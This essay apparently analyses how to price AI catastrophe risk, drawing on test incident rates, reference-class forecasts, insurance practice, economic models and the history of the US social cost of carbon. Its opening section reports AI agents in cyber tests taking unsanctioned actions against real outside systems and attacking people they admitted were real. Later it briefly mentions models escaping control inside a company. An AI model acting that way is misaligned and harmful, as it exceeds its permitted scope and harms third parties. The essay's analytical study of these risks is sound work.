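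| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic's search found 6 runs in 141,006, or about 0.004 percent. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times higher, although both organisations were testing what AI can do in cybersecurity.

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Anthropic had meant to keep its tests offline, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner left them connected. AISI's task was also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear impossible to complete within the rules. But agents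 sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation.

To get a rate for the world, a researcher would have to add up every setting in which people use AI agents:

incidents per year = (runs in setting A × chance per run in A) + (runs in setting B × chance per run in B) + …

AISI measured one of these chances, in a setting the public can't reproduce with the models it can buy. If people started a million agent runs a day, about 82,000 would take unsanctioned action against outsiders at AISI's rate, and about 43 would at Anthropic's. The first number is hard to believe, since somebody would have noticed. The second could be too high, because ordinary users rarely set agents to attack computers, or too low, because they watch agents less closely than a testing team does. AISI says it can't yet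 tell how likely the behaviour is outside tests.

The rate may also depend on how the models judge their situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes repeats of the exercise in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

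These repeats strengthen the evidence in one respect, because a test that others can run again is much better than an anecdote. Testers could switch one safeguard on, run the exercise a few hundred times and measure how far the rate falls. That fall would give a response coefficient for the safeguard, at least for small incidents with that model. Unlike asteroids, AI models can change their behaviour from one generation to the next, so the coefficient might not hold for the next model. In the three incidents that Anthropic found, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), the oldest model recognised that its target was real and kept attacking, while the newest recognised this and stopped.

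### What four quiet years prove

About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT, without an AI catastrophe. It is natural to take this as evidence that the risk is low, but it is very weak evidence. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant yearly rate, then

chance of no catastrophe in T years = e^(−rate × T)

To find the highest rate still plausible after four years without a catastrophe, a statistician sets the chance of seeing none in that time to 5 percent. This gives a rate of 3.0 ÷ 4, or about 0.75 a year. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in four years would have been above 95 percent. A rate of 0.75 means about a 53 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but the record alone doesn't rule it out.

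Lower rates take much longer to exclude:

| Yearly rate to rule out | Years without an event needed |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 300 |
| 0.0005 | 6,000 |

The last row corresponds to Jones's benchmark of 1 percent over two decades.

Counting uses of AI instead of years doesn't give a tighter limit on the risk. A billion conversations without a catastrophe limit the risk to about 3 in a billion per conversation. If those conversations took place over four years and use continues at the same rate, 250 million conversations a year, the limit is 0.75 catastrophes a year. Counting four years without a catastrophe gives the same limit.

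The calculation also assumes a constant rate. If the danger grows as models become more capable, the early years were safer than later ones will be, and the record is an even weaker guide to future risk. For extinction, the record is also biased, because only people in worlds that survived can examine it.

### Frequencies borrowed from other events

Since AI has no record of catastrophes, some forecasters use the record of events that seem similar. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of past frequencies that might apply to superhuman AI and sorted them into reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such class is close enough to give a probability. Freitas-Groff agrees that the cases are rough matches but thinks they give forecasters a reasonable starting point, which they can adjust using other arguments.

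These are his estimates for human extinction within 50 years:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other possible causes of extinction, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
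| Species that faced a newly arrived, more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. After combining the classes in several ways, Freitas-Groff concludes that the starting probability of extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

The numbers also vary widely within each class. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, the figure for AI is 50 percent. But the other great apes are intelligent too and have not wiped out other species in this way. Freitas-Groff therefore also divides the same 50 percent by the eight species of great ape, which gives about 6 percent, and by 450 species of primate, which gives 0.1 percent.

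The class of past inventions runs into the problem of the quiet record. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff gets a number above zero from a standard prior, which treats the unknown probability as if half an extinction had already occurred:

estimated chance = 0.5 ÷ (number of inventions + 1)

Counting nine broad categories of threatening invention gives an estimate of 5 percent, while counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.6 percent. The estimate changes eightfold depending on how inventions are grouped, such as whether two kinds of bomb count as one invention or two. He suggests treating such estimates as an upper bound.

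His class of AI systems to date comes closest to the astronomers' method. He fitted several curves to deaths reported in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. With a bell curve, the yearly chance that AI kills eight billion people is zero. With a Pareto curve, a power law that allows for very large events, it is between about 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on which deaths he counts. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit because the database has so few deadly incidents, and he calls this class uninformative about extinction.

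The database's severity labels would not help much either. "Critical" incidents include those in which many people died or almost died, and those that seriously disrupted a country's finances or politics. About 0.03 percent of AI companies founded since 1982 have had a critical incident, compared with 11 percent of major AI companies, so the rate also depends on which companies are counted.

For AI takeover, Freitas-Groff estimates the share of humanity's resources that AI might control, and his estimates range from 5 to 60 percent. Comparing AI to governments and companies, which combine many minds and might already count as superhuman, gives an average of 20 percent. Comparing it to species that became much more capable than their rivals gives 6 percent. Here, 20 percent means that AI controls a fifth of the resources, not that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling all of them. He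 then averages these shares with a probability, the share of major inventions that transformed the world (about 14 percent), and acknowledges the difference. An economist could not multiply the result by the cost of a catastrophe, especially since his definition of takeover includes cases that leave people better off.

One of his entries appears to be wrong. He gives the yearly chance of an asteroid over 10 km as about 7 in 10 million, or one every 1.5 million years. That is more than 20 times NEOMOD 3's rate for asteroids over 5 km, which must be more common. He seems to have entered a chance per century as a chance per year. Correcting it would hardly change his overall range, because asteroids contribute little to it. But the error is detectable only because astronomers have measured the rate independently, and a similar error in the number of threatening inventions would be much harder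 to detect.

Freitas-Groff thinks the historical cases give some reason to doubt extinction probabilities far above 50 percent and to reject the view that the risk is too small to consider. That is a fair summary of the cases he chose, but a range of 0.01 to 17 percent is about as wide as the range of opinions it was meant to narrow. It also gives a level of risk, not a response coefficient.

### Which AI losses insurers will price

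Insurers base prices on how often losses occur, and they lose money when their estimates are wrong. How they treat AI is therefore a practical test of which AI losses can be counted.

Insurers already cover many ordinary AI losses. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that a self-driving car crash often fits existing liability policies and that discrimination by an AI hiring tool may fit employment policies. Leading cyber insurers now state that their policies cover fraud by deepfake, a convincing fake video or voice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). They have some data for this, since the FBI recorded $893 million of AI-enabled fraud in the United States in 2025. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that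 the policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report.

Insurers are now reducing this exposure. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard policy forms for much of the American market published optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that one insurer, Berkley, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use or development of AI by anyone. AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called exclusions a "backward step" and will advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer insists on them.

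Where insurers offer specific cover for AI, they cap it. A cyber policy worth $5 million might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers often base the price of these policies on the model's error rate in simulations. Like AISI's rate, this one comes from test conditions, but insurers can correct it as claims arrive. The largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover, which the head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, says does not exist.

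The risk to insurers depends on how many claims one error causes, as well as the size of each loss. An Aon executive says that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 claims caused by an error at one AI provider. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that a bad chatbot answer may reach thousands of customers, whereas an employee's bad email reaches one.

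An insurer could know exactly how often a loss occurs and still refuse to cover it if many customers would suffer it at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million this year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims costing $100 million, and the total should exceed about $124 million in only one year in a hundred. If all the customers use the same AI model and fail together, the average yearly cost is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year in a hundred.

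The exclusions are therefore poor evidence that an AI catastrophe is likely. They show that insurers can't limit how much they might have to pay at once. They may also be temporary, since insurers once excluded cyber-attack losses in a similar way and later sold separate policies for them.

Premiums for existing cover contain almost no information about catastrophic risk either, because payouts are capped. Suppose the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster rises from 0.01 to 1 percent. Expected harm to society rises from $1 billion to $100 billion a year. The expected payout on a $50 million policy that covers the disaster rises from $5,000 to $500,000, so the insurer needs to price in only one part in 200,000 of the added harm. Cover against human extinction would be worthless at any level of risk, because nobody would be left to pay or collect a claim.

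## How far the price moves with the probability

At $10 million per life, Jones values removing a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person, and this value changes in proportion to the probability. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by AI was 0.38 percent, which gives a value of $38,000. The AI experts' median was 3 percent, which gives $300,000. A quarter of the experts forecast 12 percent or more, which gives at least $1.2 million.

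The $1.2 million is too high to take literally, since it is about 14 times US GDP per person. Valuing a life at $10 million means that people would pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but most couldn't pay at the same rate to avoid a 12 percent chance.

The date of the catastrophe matters too. Jones assumes it would come in ten years. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live would then lose only 30 of them, so Jones lowers the value of that life to $7.5 million. The same rule would give that person a value of zero for a catastrophe 40 years away, and the tournament's forecasts run to 2100. Most of the benefit of preventing a late catastrophe would go to people who are now children or not yet born, so the price also depends on how much weight they are given.

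### What the AI and carbon ranges contain

The $1.2 million is 32 times the $38,000. The top of Moore's range of carbon prices is 27 times the bottom, so the AI figure might seem only slightly softer than a carbon price. But the ranges cover different things:

| Range | Top ÷ bottom | Uncertainty included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rennert's carbon price, $44 to $413 | 9 | Emissions, economic growth, climate, harm to health and farming | Choice of discount rate, most tipping points, several kinds of damage |
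| Moore's carbon price, $32 to $874 | 27 | Also discounting and differences between models | Harms that few studies cover |
| Value of removing AI risk, $38,000 to $1.2 million | 32 | Disagreement about the probability | Value of a life, timing, future generations, effect of one more training run |

The AI range reflects variation in only one input, the probability. If the value of a life also varies from $5 million to $15 million, as in Jones's simulations, the range widens to between $19,000 and $1.8 million, a factor of 95. Both carbon ranges cover 90 percent of the results, whereas the middle half of the experts' AI forecasts alone spans a factor of 48. The carbon figures are prices for one more tonne, while the AI figures are the value of removing the whole risk.

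### How much to spend

A budget for safety work moves less than the simple value does. In Jones's model, the first money spent on safety removes the most risk and later money removes less. With his central assumptions, the relation is

remaining risk = original risk × (½ + ½ × e^(−6.9 × s))

where s is the share of GDP that society spends each year for ten years. Half of the risk can never be removed at any cost. Spending one year's GDP, spread over the decade, would remove half of the rest and so lower a 1 percent risk to 0.75 percent. Jones assumes this relation and has no data from which to measure it.

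| Original risk | Simple value per person | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 0 |
| 0.38% | $38,000 | 5% |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | 8.3% |
| 1% | $100,000 | 15.8% |
| 2% | $200,000 | 23.2% |
| 3% | $300,000 | 27% |
| 12% | $1.2 million | 41% |

Jones gives the spending for probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 percent. The other rows come from solving his equation with the tournament's probabilities and his other assumptions unchanged, so they treat a risk by 2100 as if it would arrive in ten years.

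When the risk rises 32-fold, from 0.38 to 12 percent, the best level of spending rises only about eightfold, because each extra dollar removes less risk and people miss it more as their consumption shrinks. At the lower end, though, the best budget is very sensitive to the risk estimate. Below a risk of about 0.24 percent, even the first dollar costs more than it saves, so the best budget is zero. Halving the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent would therefore cut the best budget from 5 percent of GDP to nothing.

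Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs. When he drew the risk uniformly from 0 to 2 percent, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. With a range of 0 to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent, and only 13 percent of runs gave zero. The simulations account for uncertainty about the risk, but the average depends on the upper limit, which Jones chose.

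### How much risk is worth taking

A price also depends on what people would give up by slowing AI down. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < growth rate

Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the left side is 6 percent and society should go ahead. At 2 percent, it is 12 percent and society should stop at once. He calls both risks "completely made up". They would be hard to tell apart with a survey, yet they lead to opposite policies.

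If society does use the AI, how long it should do so depends on risk aversion. Economists measure this with a coefficient that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so growth can raise well-being without limit. Jones finds that society should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of about a third. At a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

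The difference arises because well-being has a ceiling when the coefficient is above 1. At a coefficient of 2, if today's well-being is 6, infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. People already near the ceiling have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask a similar question about AI that takes over all important decisions. They assume 30 percent annual growth after the takeover and a 3 percent discount rate. The table shows, for each paper, the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

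| Risk aversion | Jones | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | not given |

Jones's first figure is for a coefficient of 1.01, and the 10 percent comes from using a coefficient of 1.5 in his equation. Jones put the limit at "2% or less" for coefficients of 2 and 3 in slides from August 2025, but the paper's figure for a coefficient of 2 is more than twice that.

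Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as realistic, so 0.28 percent is their main result. By that standard the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is already too dangerous, whereas on Jones's figures even the experts' 3 percent is acceptable. The papers use the same kind of formula for well-being, so the 37-fold gap between them at the same risk aversion needs explaining.

Most of the difference between Growiec and Prettner's result and Jones's comes from the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at the minimum consumption that keeps a person alive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, the minimum would be little more than a dollar a year, which is far too low. This assumption puts people today so close to the ceiling on well-being that growth can hardly improve their lives. At a coefficient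 of 1.5, it also makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's work. With Jones's value of life and Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates, the largest acceptable risk would be about 16 percent.

The 16 percent figure isn't necessarily right. Jones's value comes from small risks to individuals, and many people would think the extinction of humanity worse than the same number of separate deaths. His limits rise to between 26 and 29 percent, at coefficients of 3 and 2, if AI halves ordinary death rates and speeds up growth. But 0.28 percent doesn't follow from ordinary risk aversion alone.

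Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would pay to remove the risk if AI development can't be stopped. Here they set the coefficient to 1, because higher values imply giving up almost everything. For an extinction risk at the moment of takeover, their equation simplifies to

share of consumption given up every year = 1 − e^(−20.8 × risk)

This gives 87.5 percent of consumption for a 10 percent risk, as they report. The tournament's risk estimates of 0.38, 3 and 12 percent give about 8, 46 and 92 percent. So even where the models all imply that the risk justifies spending, the amount ranges from the size of a large defence budget to nearly everything people consume.

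They conclude that paying at least 10 percent of consumption a year is justified even at the low probabilities stated by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers the danger negligible. The calculation assumes a 1 percent risk at takeover and another 1 percent risk 50 years later, but their table lists LeCun's overall estimate as below 0.01 percent. They reconcile the two by assuming, to illustrate his view, that a takeover has only a 0.5 percent chance. Someone who held that view would not need to pay 10 percent today. At an overall risk of 0.01 percent, the simplified equation gives about 0.2 percent of consumption.

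### Why 3 percent is not yet a charge

All these results start from the total risk, but a charge has to be based on the risk that a training run or release adds, which depends on what the developer's rivals do.

Suppose ten companies each plan one large training run, and the total risk of extinction is 3 percent if all of them go ahead. The average is 0.3 percentage points per run. The table shows what happens if one company, A, cancels its run. The last column covers only the 340 million people in the United States, valued at $10 million each.

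| If A cancels | Risk that remains | Marginal risk of A's run | Charge on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals build the same dangerous model anyway | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| Rivals carry on, and each run has its own separate risk | 2.7% | 0.3 points | $10 trillion |
| Rivals feel less hurried and test more, so each of the nine runs has a risk of 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.2 points | $41 trillion |

The marginal risk can be negative. If A is the most careful of the ten and a careless newcomer replaces it with a run that carries a 0.5 percent risk, the total risk rises to 3.2 percent, so a charge that drove A out would do harm.

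Company executives often place themselves in the table's top row. In an interview with Stanford GSB, Jones paraphrases their reasoning as "Even if I slow down, whatever happens is going to happen." If that is true of all ten companies, each has a marginal risk of zero, although together they cause a risk of 3 percent. A tax equal to each company's marginal harm would then be zero. But if nine had already stopped, the last one's marginal risk would be the full 3 percentage points.

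A regulator in this position can find the right charge only by comparing the gain from all ten runs with the harm from all ten, much as Pindyck averages over a large cut in emissions instead of pricing the last tonne. A charge on every company could still work if it was high enough to stop them all, but the regulator could not work out that level from the marginal risk of a single run.

The positive charges in the table amount to a ban, since $41 trillion is more than a year's US GDP. A company might pay the charge only if the marginal risk were tiny. A one-in-a-million increase would cost $3.4 billion if only American lives counted. To set that charge, forecasters who disagree about whether the total risk is 0.38 or 12 percent would have to estimate differences of 0.0001 percentage points.

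### A survey question for marginal risk

None of the surveys behind the probabilities above asked about the marginal risk of a training run or a release. Growiec and Prettner say that, to their knowledge, nobody had asked experts to estimate the separate steps in their calculation, such as the chance of a takeover. Trout's proposed survey comes closer because it would ask about a training run of a given size, but his sample question doesn't specify what rival developers do.

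A fuller question could describe ten companies that each plan to train a model with ten times as much compute as any before it. Respondents would then estimate the probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2040 if

- all ten companies go ahead;
- A cancels and the other nine keep to their plans;
- A cancels and the other nine respond as the respondent expects;
- all ten cancel.

A's marginal risk is the fall in risk when A alone cancels its training run, with or without a response from its rivals. If all ten companies cancel, the fall is the most that an industry-wide rule could achieve. A survey on releases could use the same scenarios but replace the training run with a particular model and a stated set of safeguards. It would also have to specify whether A keeps using the model internally if it isn't released.

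Each person should answer for all four scenarios, so that a general tendency to give high or low probabilities partly cancels out. But people who see the scenarios side by side may feel they ought to give different answers. Most would also round, so someone who answers "3 percent" for every scenario might believe that A makes no difference, or that the difference is too small to mention.

Asking how much the risk would fall in relative terms avoids the rounding, but it brings the total back into the price:

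marginal risk = total risk × share that disappears if A cancels

Suppose everyone agrees that cancelling would remove a tenth of the risk. If the total risk is 0.38 percent, the marginal risk is 0.038 percentage points and the charge is $1.3 trillion. If the total is 12 percent, the marginal risk is 1.2 points and the charge is $41 trillion. The charges differ by the same factor of 32 as the estimates of total risk, and any disagreement about the share removed would widen that gap.

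### What to charge for

The charge also needs a base, the thing that officials count and tax. Faivre and Cen use the electricity demand of data centres to show how the base affects behaviour. A tax on electricity use encourages companies to use less, while a tax on the capacity they reserve encourages them to keep their demand steady. Officials can meter electricity use, but they would struggle to separate the part that goes to AI.

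Jones raises the idea of taxing GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and spending the revenue on safety research. Chips are easy to count when a factory sells them, but like a flat tax on compute, a GPU tax would fall equally on dangerous research and safety testing. Its effect on risk would also depend on how well the government spent the money, which is as uncertain in practice as in Jones's model.

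A charge on training compute falls more directly on the most capable models. Developers could reduce it by finding more efficient algorithms, or by training a smaller model and giving it more computing time for each task, which might leave the danger unchanged. A charge on releases would apply to a model whatever it cost to train, and could vary with the model's safeguards. It would also give developers a reason to keep their strongest models for internal use. That might prevent misuse by outsiders, but it would not stop a model from escaping control inside the company or speeding up the development of its successor.

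Faivre and Cen list developers, companies that deploy AI and data centre owners as candidates to pay the tax. Data centre owners may not know what their customers are training, and developers, who do know, could rent computers in a country without the tax. Faivre and Cen expect some companies to move computing abroad if a tax on electricity or water makes that cheaper. When a data centre moves, the town it leaves no longer has to supply its water. But the risk of extinction is the same wherever a model is trained, so moving a training run abroad to avoid the tax only reduces the revenue.

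## What makes such a price credible, and the alternatives to a single figure

A damage price is scientifically credible if others can reproduce it and evidence can change it, legally credible if an agency can defend it in court as a reasoned decision, and politically credible if it survives a change of government. The United States has tested a carbon figure on all three counts. It has no federal carbon tax, but since 2010 its agencies have used an official social cost of carbon when weighing the costs and benefits of regulations.

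Carbon figures are fairly credible scientifically. Anyone can rerun a model like Rennert's with different inputs, and outside critics found the faults that led Kotz's team to retract its damage estimate. Courts have mostly let the official figure stand, but presidents have changed or withdrawn it.

### What judges asked of a carbon figure

The official figure exists largely because a court rejected the alternative of putting no value on carbon emissions. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set fuel economy standards for light trucks. In its calculations, it added fuel-saving technology to each manufacturer's fleet until the next improvement cost as much as it was worth. NHTSA put money values on air pollution, noise, congestion and energy security, but not on lower carbon emissions, whose value it considered too uncertain.

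Environmental groups and several states sued. NHTSA's lawyers argued that giving carbon no value was different from giving it a value of zero. "We fail to see the difference," wrote the judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). The court had ruled against the agency in November 2007 and issued a revised opinion in August 2008.

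They reasoned that the published values the challengers cited, though wide-ranging, did not start at zero. NHTSA's own lawyer conceded that the range started at $3 per ton of carbon. The agency had also priced other uncertain benefits. The omission mattered, because a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had used $50 per ton of carbon ($13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide), and one of the groups calculated that this value could raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon. NHTSA planned to raise them by only 1.5 miles per gallon between 2008 and 2011.

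The ruling is narrower than the general claim that having no price means a price of zero. NHTSA had chosen to set its standard by adding up costs and benefits, so leaving out a large benefit distorted the sum. The judges also distinguished this case from an older one about a waste incinerator, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had declined to count the benefits of recycling. The challengers there had no hard evidence that recycling would reduce the incinerator's pollution, and they lost.

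*Court rules for DOE, upholding Obama's social cost of carbon* (Reilly, 2016) reports the first court ruling on the official figure itself, in August 2016. Companies had challenged efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators, and the Department of Energy had used the figure in calculating the benefits of those standards. The court upheld the standards and found that the department had "acted in a manner worthy of our deference". The court was judging whether the department had reasoned properly, so it might have accepted a different figure too.

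Later cases settled less. Two groups of states sued over the figure in 2021. In February 2022 a district judge in Louisiana blocked its use, but an appeals court lifted the block a month later. Both lawsuits failed because the states could not show that the figure had injured them, so the appeals courts never decided whether it was sound.

### One climate, several prices

The table follows the timeline in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (Carbon Dioxide, Methane, Nitrous Oxide)* (2017, last updated January 2026).

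| Date | Official position | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $36 a ton | Technical update |
| 2017–2020 | Much lower figures | Most agencies counted only harm inside the United States, discounted at 3 and 7 percent |
| February 2021 | $51 | Return to the earlier method, adjusted for inflation |
| November 2023 | $190, from the EPA | New models and a discount rate of 2 percent |
| 2025 | No official figure | Presidential order |

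More than 95 percent of the world's people live outside the United States, so counting only domestic harm removes most of the damage. Discounting at 7 percent removes most of the rest, leaving a figure of a few dollars a ton.

None of this came from new knowledge about the climate. From 2010 to 2021 the official calculations used the same distribution of climate sensitivity, based on Roe and Baker's formula. The EPA updated the climate science for its $190 figure, but in Rennert's similar model the lower discount rate accounted for most of the increase. Even within one administration, the price varied widely with the discount rate. When the official figure was $51, the same models gave $14 at a rate of 5 percent and $76 at 2.5 percent, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

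In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that maintained the figure. In May the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies how to proceed without it. The memo's signatory, Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, tells them to analyse greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires. Even where a court requires them to count emissions, they should not put a money value on them, because the uncertainties are "too great". (Clark appears as a lawyer for the challengers in the Seventh Circuit's *Zero Zone, Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Energy* (2016), the refrigerator case.)

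NHTSA had lost in court with nearly the same argument. In response, the memo points out that no Supreme Court ruling requires agencies to price emissions. If an appeals court does require it, the memo says agencies should ask the Justice Department about nonacquiescence, the practice of declining to follow an appeals court's ruling in other cases. So legal credibility did not protect the figure from a government willing to contest the rulings.

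The memo lists eight sources of uncertainty. One is whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. Others are population, economic growth, technology and the discount rate, which would remain uncertain even if everyone agreed about the physics.

In February 2026 the EPA went further and repealed its endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Most federal climate rules depended on it. *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that the agency had drafted passages claiming that scientists exaggerate the danger, but deleted them and relied on legal arguments. By September the agency was undoing more rules. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* says this lays the groundwork for abandoning climate regulation, though the courts may not allow a complete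 retreat.

The physical evidence seems to have limited what the government was prepared to argue, but not what it did. A well-measured climate sensitivity doesn't determine how much weight a country should give to harm to foreigners or harm in 2150, so a president who wants a different price can change those weights without disputing the sensitivity.

An AI price would have the same weakness. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so valuing everyone's life equally, instead of counting only Americans' lives, would multiply a charge by more than 20. A hostile government could also replace the experts.

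A tax written into law would be harder to remove than a figure set by presidential order. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax measures through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. That makes an AI tax easier to enact than many other rules, but the next majority could repeal it in the same way. An unstable tax rate would also do more damage than an unstable carbon figure. Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz found that few of the Obama administration's analyses depended on the carbon figure, whereas a change in a tax rate directly changes what companies pay.

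### The case against an AI price, and for one

Pindyck complained that carbon models create an illusory "perception of knowledge and precision." The complaint applies even more strongly to AI. Multiplying the tournament experts' 3 percent by 340 million American lives at $10 million each gives an expected loss of $102 trillion. The 3 percent is a median of opinions, so the $102 trillion is less precise than it looks.

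Critics also object that analysts can decide on an outcome and then select the value that justifies it. Lesser argues this in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, a paper against using the figure in energy policy. He calls the figure a "thumb on the scale", the same phrase the Ninth Circuit used for leaving carbon out. He also counts climate sensitivity among the inputs that modellers choose. That goes too far, because a modeller who chose 8 °C would have to explain why it conflicts with evidence from the last ice age. An official choosing between the estimates of superforecasters and AI experts has no comparable evidence to explain, and can cite a real survey for either choice.

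A charge would impose costs on developers and their customers on grounds that, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, reasonable people can reject. But having no charge imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it, so the argument about legitimacy isn't enough on its own to decide whether to have one.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would help only in part. The carbon challengers won because they had a range of values for one more ton, and the range began above zero. Estimates of total AI risk usually begin above zero too, but a charge must be based on the risk added by one more training run, which may be zero or negative. At least until someone produces evidence about that marginal risk, a government that declined to set a price could compare itself to the EPA in the incinerator case.

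A better argument for acting comes from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the package would cut the chance of one over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points. The rest is arithmetic:

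0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The $7 million is the lowest value of a life that the US Department of Transportation uses, and 7 percent is the highest standard discount rate. Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes. It would pass even if only people alive today counted, since they would receive about 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion. This matters for political credibility because Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject a policy that demanded extreme sacrifices for future generations, but could accept one in their own interest.

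The weak point is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what we know, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This mostly restates the estimate rather than supporting it. Their case is firmer for pandemics because it can rest on how often they have happened, without forecasts of an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic of that size has come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost. They have no similar frequency for AI, and they call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

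### The probability at which a measure pays for itself

Shulman and Thornley remark that it often suffices for a risk to exceed some low value. The earlier example of a safety measure costing $1,000 per person used the same idea, known as break-even analysis. Analysts can also apply it to the fall in risk:

break-even fall in risk = cost of the measure ÷ value of avoiding the catastrophe

On their figures, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so the $400 billion package breaks even at about 0.06 points. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the cost. On its own, that part breaks even at 0.0015 points, or about 1 in 65,000.

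One can judge whether that reduction is plausible by comparing it with the total risk. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent risk from AI over a century, or about 1 percent per decade. On that estimate, the $10 billion would have to remove about one part in 700 of the risk. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 is about 0.05 percent per decade, so the spending would have to remove about 3 percent of the risk. Somebody who finds both reductions plausible can support the spending without choosing between Ord and the superforecasters.

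Break-even analysis still depends on an uncertain number, which is now how much the spending reduces the risk. People may readily agree on that number for a cheap measure with an obvious mechanism, such as funding research on whether safeguards work. But the method is too permissive when the loss is huge. If only American lives count, at $10 million each, a $34 billion measure against extinction breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and nobody can tell such a small fall from no change or a small rise. Break-even analysis also shows only whether a particular measure is worth its cost, so it doesn't provide the rate that a tax needs.

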